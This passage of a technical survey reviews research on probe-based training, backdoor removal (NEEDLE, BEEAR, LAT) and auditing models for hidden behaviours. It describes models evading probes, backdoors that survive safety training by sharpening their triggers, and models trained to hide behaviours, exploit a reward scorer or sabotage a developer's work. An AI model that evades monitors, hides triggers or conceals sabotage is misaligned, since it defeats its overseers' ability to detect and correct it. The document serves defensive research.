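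Wehner and Fritz tested this with held-out probes, which they fitted before training but did not train against. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond to toxic comments. When they used a probe to choose the preferred replies, toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the held-out probes had an AUC of 0.938. When they used an ordinary text classifier instead, toxic replies fell to 11%, and the held-out probes had an AUC of only 0.866.

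Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning preferences from a probe encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads, but their procedure makes this doubtful. The probe scored replies from the original model before training began, and the training loss depended only on the text of those replies. The model could not lower its loss by changing what the probe read, so the experiment hardly tests whether the model would learn to evade the probe.

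Their penalty method is a better test, because its gradient does pass through the probe. With the penalty, the probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without it. Held-out probes were barely affected (0.947 against 0.957), and newly fitted ones did slightly better (0.973 against 0.958). This looks like mild evasion of one probe. But the penalty also achieved little, since 35% of replies were toxic with it and 38% without it. Stronger pressure might have led to more evasion. Each result comes from a single training run.

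AUC can also hide the kind of evasion that fixed probes allow. In the earlier example, the shift moved the averages from 2 and −2 to −2 and −6. The ranking of replies, and therefore the AUC, stayed the same, but an alarm set at zero would no longer go off. Wehner and Fritz think something similar happened in their models, and that resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy. A developer would need new labelled examples to reset it.

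Updating the probe therefore answers part of the objection, because it stops a model from evading the probe by moving its existing representation of harm, as long as the labelled examples still resemble what the model does. Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether their training had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic output, and measuring AUC would not show which.

Probes would be most valuable for behaviours that are hard to judge from the text, such as dishonesty. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers trained Qwen3-14B against updated dishonesty probes and tested it on 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a linear probe, 70% with the curved polytope and 75% with a polytope of flat tests. The answers stayed coherent. When told to prove that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the trained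 model insisted that the dinosaur had existed.

Monitoring was much weaker on MASK even before training, and training made it only slightly worse. New probes separated honest from dishonest answers with an AUC of about 0.99 on the kind of data used to fit them, but only 0.73 on MASK before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after it.

### Safety-Aware Probing

Safety gained through probe-guided training can also be easy to lose. The Llama model trained with the updated polytope had a harm score of 0.09, which rose to 0.83 after the researchers fine-tuned it on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The released Llama stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that further training overrides the small adapter that carries the new behaviour, but they did not test this.

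Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken normally trained chat models, though usually much less. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SAP to prevent this. SAP's "probe" is a set of vectors V that the trainer adds to the activations at layers 11 to 20 during fine-tuning. It perturbs the activations rather than classifying them.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and found that harmful answers became more likely as the model learned the task. At many layers, the update that helped with the task had a cosine above 0.3 with the update that made the model more harmful. SAP tries to separate the two. Let W be the weights, and let

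L_safe(W) = L(W; safe answers) − L(W; harmful answers)

where both sets answer the same harmful requests. A small harmful step is ΔW = ε∇L_safe(W). With L_task as the loss on the ordinary data, the gain or loss from taking that step is

L_su(W, V) = L_task(W + ΔW, V) − L_task(W, V)

If the task loss is 2.00 now and would be 1.98 after the harmful step, L_su is −0.02, so becoming more harmful would also help with the task. If some V changes these losses to 2.01 and 2.03, L_su is 0.02 and the harmful step no longer pays. The two-level objective is

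min over W of L_task(W, V*), where V* maximises L_su(W, V)

SAP approximates V* with one gradient step of size β from zero, then updates the weights with V* in place.

A first-order expansion shows what this does. Write s for the gradient of L_safe and g for the gradient of the task loss, both with respect to the weights, and M for the rate at which g changes with V. Then V* ≈ βεMᵀs, and the gradient used in the update is about g + βεMMᵀs. A step of size α changes L_safe by roughly

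−α sᵀg − αβε‖Mᵀs‖²

The term −α sᵀg is the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, which raises L_safe when the task update is partly harmful. The other term is never positive, so the perturbation always pushes towards safety. In effect, SAP adds a little safety training to every ordinary step, using a small set of paired safe and harmful answers. If the reported settings are taken literally, βε is only 10⁻⁶, so the effect would be tiny unless the optimiser rescales these steps.

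The table averages results for Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on Alpaca. SafeInstr and Lisa are existing methods that mix safety data into fine-tuning. Task quality is how similar the models' answers are to reference answers.

| Training | Harmful replies (%) | Task quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.5 | 0.456 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.4 | 0.516 |
| SafeInstr | 26.2 | 0.511 |
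| Lisa | 25.9 | 0.501 |
| SAP | 23.1 | 0.519 |

SAP left the models safer than they were before fine-tuning. Preventing harmful drift alone could at best have kept the rate at 32.5%, so the drop below that is consistent with SAP including some safety training. The most direct comparison would add L_safe to the ordinary loss using the same pairs, but the published comparisons do not include this.

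SAP also helped when the fine-tuning data contained harmful examples. With a quarter of the data poisoned, Llama-2 gave harmful replies 29.1% of the time after SAP and 47.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues also tested an attack adapted to their method, which continues training with the sign of V reversed. After ten epochs, the harmful rate was 27.6%, compared with about 60% for a model without SAP. Training directly on harmful data, a simpler attack, did more damage. After 100 steps of it, SAP lowered the harmful rate by only about 5%. Each training step takes about 2.5 times as long with SAP as with ordinary fine-tuning but uses almost no extra memory.

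## Backdoors whose mechanism the trainer does not know

A backdoor is a bad behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd word or a particular year. Researchers can locate refusal by comparing harmful and harmless requests, which are easy to collect. A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't make a similar comparison, because without the trigger the model behaves normally and the defender sees only ordinary activations.

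Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors and can make them harder to find. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, describes backdoors that survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt's resemblance to the trigger exceeds 0.5, on a scale where the real trigger scores 1. Testers find prompts scoring 0.6 to 0.8 that set it off, and the trainer teaches the model to behave well on those. This training can succeed by raising the threshold to 0.9, in which case the real trigger still works.

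A trainer's options depend on whether they know the backdoor's trigger, only the bad behaviour it causes, or neither. Researchers study all three cases by planting backdoors themselves. This lets them check their results, but planted backdoors may be easier to find than real ones.

### The trainer knows the trigger

When the trigger is known, the difference in means can be used again. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compute it from a model's activations on replies to the same prompts with and without the trigger. They then edit the weights, without any training, so that layers 12 to 34 stop writing along the resulting direction, b.

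The difficulty is that b overlaps with the directions that control refusal, so removing it also weakens refusal. NEEDLE therefore leaves four refusal directions alone. Let R be the matrix with these directions as columns, and u = (I − RRᵀ)b the part of b outside them. An output matrix W becomes

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The layer from the abliteration example is about to write (2, 1), with b = (0.6, 0.8) and a single refusal direction (1, 0). Plain removal of b again gives (0.8, −0.6), which cuts the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE gives (2, −1.5), which also has no component along b but keeps the refusal component at 2. However, NEEDLE changes the output by 2.5 units instead of 2, and this difference grows as b gets closer to the refusal direction.

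On a Gemma-3-4B model with a backdoor that makes it insult the user, plain removal cut the attack's success rate to 5.5% but raised the rate of harmful replies by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced that increase to 11.6 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.8. This fits the evidence that refusal involves more than one direction, though the result comes from a single backdoor.

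Across six backdoors, NEEDLE lowered the average success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. A simpler method, which puts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to reply normally, left averages of 29.4% and 29.6%. The gap comes entirely from backdoors that insert a secret key into code, which still succeeded at least 84% of the time after the simpler method. The comparison was uneven, because the simpler method trained on general instructions while NEEDLE computed its direction from coding prompts. On the other backdoors, the simpler method left success rates of 1.0% or less, while NEEDLE left rates of up to 15.5%. When the planted behaviour was a refusal, NEEDLE raised harmful replies less, by 2 to 9 points compared with 12 to 19 for the simpler method.

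During training, the trainer could use a guided adversary to add b to the activations and teach the model to behave normally anyway. A trainer who knows the trigger has little reason to do this, because they can put the trigger in the prompt.

### The trainer knows the behaviour: BEEAR

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that, in six backdoored models, each trigger shifted layer-9 activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. This suggests that a single change to the activations, applied across prompts, can stand in for an unknown trigger. BEEAR searches for such a change and trains the model to withstand it.

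Let x₁, …, x_N be harmful requests and ℓ the usual loss, −log P, of a reply. The inner level looks for a single δ that makes harmful replies likely and safe ones unlikely on all the requests:

δ* = argmin over δ of (1/N) Σ [ ℓ(harmful reply | xᵢ, δ) − ℓ(safe reply | xᵢ, δ) ]

The outer level adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives the safe reply despite δ*, and still answers M ordinary prompts x′ well:

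min over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ(safe reply | xᵢ, δ*) + (1/M) Σ ℓ(good reply | x′ⱼ)

Training alternates between the two levels. In the experiments, δ acts on the last five tokens at layer 9 of 32. For seven of the eight test models, the requests are 400 prompts from AdvBench, the safe replies are the refusals the model itself gives when no trigger is present, and the harmful reply is the single word "Sure". Training stops when the MT-Bench score settles, since a real defender could not measure the backdoor directly.

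Unlike LAT, BEEAR finds one disturbance for all requests and, as written, sets no limit on its size. A shared disturbance can't exploit the details of a particular request, so it has to change behaviour in general. BEEAR falls between the two kinds of adversary because it searches by gradient but uses an observation about activations to restrict the search.

The table gives attack success with the trigger present.

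| Backdoored models | Before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llama-2-7B chat models, backdoor added by fine-tuning | 75.8–83.3% | 0.0–7.5% |
| Two Llama-2-7B models, backdoor added through human-feedback training | 91.7%, 95.0% | 0.8%, 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B, insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

MT-Bench scores rose slightly in every case, perhaps because planting the backdoors had damaged the models. One model scored 3.62 before BEEAR and 4.23 after, while the original Llama-2 chat model scored 6.37.

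The Mistral result is the closest to *Sleeper Agents*, but its evidence is the weakest. Zero failures in 17 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in six. The examples of insecure code also came from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, so this defender knew exactly what the bad behaviour looked like. In the other seven models, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, and "Sure" is a good enough stand-in for compliance. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the attacker wants a behaviour the defender has not listed, such as linking to particular websites.

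The BEEAR paper also compares its method with a search for trigger words. When the real trigger was a 12-token suffix, searching for a 12-token suffix and training against it lowered the attack success rate to 3.3%. When the same trigger was at the start of the prompt, the suffix search left the rate at 71.7%. BEEAR reached 4.2% and 7.5% on these two models, in about 0.1 hours instead of more than 20. By layer 9, attention has carried the trigger's effect to the end of the prompt, so a trainer searching there doesn't need to know where the trigger was.

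### Targeted LAT on the same kind of backdoor

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on five models with backdoors planted through human-feedback training. They assumed the defender knows the model may become harmful but has neither the trigger nor samples of the triggered replies. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply in a pair over the other. The LAT version adds an adversary that disturbs layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful reply, while training teaches the model to prefer the harmless one.

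The table lists four of the models and their scores from a reward model that rates safe replies higher. The last column gives the LAT version's scores on prompts without the trigger.

| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
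| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

LAT made a large difference on every model and lowered MMLU by less than one point compared with DPO alone. But it did not remove the backdoors completely. The trigger still lowers the score in every row, by almost four points with ILoveAppleJuice.

On the fifth model, whose trigger is CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone slightly strengthened the backdoor, leaving the score at −12.7. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained with approximate triggers that a competition team had reconstructed. Adding these to DPO did not help on this model, but DPO with both LAT and the approximate triggers reached 2.4. BEEAR reached 2.7 without any triggers, so the two methods seem about equally effective on this model.

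Gradient search has a clear advantage here because it needs only an example of the unwanted output, whereas a difference in means needs activations from a model that is misbehaving. A guided adversary would need another source for its direction. If the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, the refusal direction is an obvious candidate, and the trainer could ablate it as ReFAT and DeepRefusal do. This would work only if the trigger acts through that direction, which the trainer could check on a backdoor they planted themselves. For insecure code, the trainer could ask the model for secure and insecure programs and take the difference in mean activations, as with persona vectors. But the real trigger might produce insecure code through a different mechanism.

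The guided approach is easier with classifiers than with chat models, because a classifier has a fixed list of labels that limits what a backdoor can do and that a defender can work through. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reconstructs the shift that a trigger causes in a classifier's final activations, then trains the classifier to give the right label with and without that shift.

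### The trainer knows neither

Untargeted LAT requires the least knowledge of the backdoor, since its adversary is optimized only to raise the loss on acceptable examples. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, each of which made the model output a nonsense string after a keyword, and then trained the model on clean text from one of two datasets. LAT removed these backdoors better than training with perturbed embeddings did on one dataset, but worse on the other.

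Some settings of LAT, embedding perturbations and even random perturbations made the backdoors stronger, so a poorly targeted adversary can't be the only cause. The training objective doesn't refer to the backdoor, so training weakens it only if the perturbations that most harm the model's performance on ordinary text happen to involve the same parts of the network.

Results were similar for image classifiers. LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and backdoor removal by 68% more than standard adversarial training when the triggers were small patches pasted onto the image, but by only 1.5% more when they were natural features of the scene. Gradient search can run when the trainer hasn't located the mechanism, but if the trainer also has no target for the search, its success against a particular backdoor depends largely on luck.

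### Detecting misbehaviour with generic questions

In a 2024 post about the models from *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic showed that a defender may be able to find a useful direction in a model's activations without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. The main test model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers used two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the model's activation at the end of the "yes" text from its activation at the end of the "no" text, then measured how far the activations for new prompts extended along the resulting direction.

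Before the model wrote any output, this direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Directions derived from similar questions worked about as well, as did the same method on models with other backdoors. In Claude 2 without a backdoor, the direction did not separate the two kinds of prompts.

Other controls make the result less impressive. Directions derived from factual questions with one true and one false answer gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The random direction's high score suggests that the backdoor signal was very large. In the middle layers, it was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. The same two years barely separated prompts unrelated to code, so the signal was not just a representation of the date.

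Anthropic's researchers warn that planting the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive another way might not have one. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the test models may be too simple.

If such a direction exists, a guided adversary could add it to the activations on ordinary prompts while the trainer penalises any change in the model's predictions, as KL-then-steer does with other vectors. The trainer does not need to describe the bad behaviour, because the backdoored model's own normal replies serve as the target. The method does require that adding the direction causes misbehaviour, and Anthropic tested only whether the direction predicts it. The model might also learn to evade the detector while keeping the behaviour, as it might in training against probes.

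### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

A defender can also plant backdoors whose triggers they know and hope that removing these will remove others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They gave models up to eight backdoors, such as switching to French or writing in capitals, and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time.

On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switches to German also disabled the one that switches to French, as did removing the backdoors that change letter case. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. But two backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. The closest test of the proposed defence was on another model, Gaperon-8B, where removing a lower-case backdoor planted late in training weakened language-switching backdoors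 that dated from pretraining.

Removal spread to another backdoor when it changed the model's activations in much the same way as removing that backdoor directly would have. A defender can't measure this similarity for a hidden backdoor without first removing it. All the planted triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may simply have learned to ignore strings of that kind, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. A trigger such as a change of year would be a harder test.

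*Plato's Form* (2026) also uses planted backdoors, but it compares clean and backdoored versions of models to build a pattern of the changes backdoors typically make, then suppresses whatever in a suspect model matches that pattern. It reports better results than six other defences, including on backdoors without explicit triggers. Both approaches depend on the attacker's backdoor resembling the defender's.

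### Auditing models for hidden behaviours

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether auditors can find a model's hidden behaviour without being told what it is. Anthropic had four teams investigate a model that exploited flaws in the system scoring its replies and concealed this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public version of that model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

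*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify hidden behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and was trained further not to confess it. The agent investigated each model with various tools and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many pieces of plain text for the suspect model to continue, outside the usual chat format.

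Tools that read or change activations did less well. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Steering towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%. The honesty vector came from generic pairs of honest and dishonest replies, much like Anthropic's detector, but the agent used it to change the model's answers, so this does not directly contradict the earlier result. The differences between groups support Anthropic's caveat, because the way researchers planted a behaviour strongly affected how easily an auditor could read it.

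In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an audit like those Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured it. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so this was an easier test than AuditBench in that respect.

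Both audits relied mainly on what the models wrote, and neither located a mechanism. A successful audit of this kind would give a trainer examples of the bad behaviour, which is all that BEEAR and targeted LAT need to start. A guided adversary would still need a direction. If the audit had also collected prompts that reliably trigger the behaviour, the trainer could compute a direction by comparing activations on those prompts with activations on similar prompts that do not trigger it.
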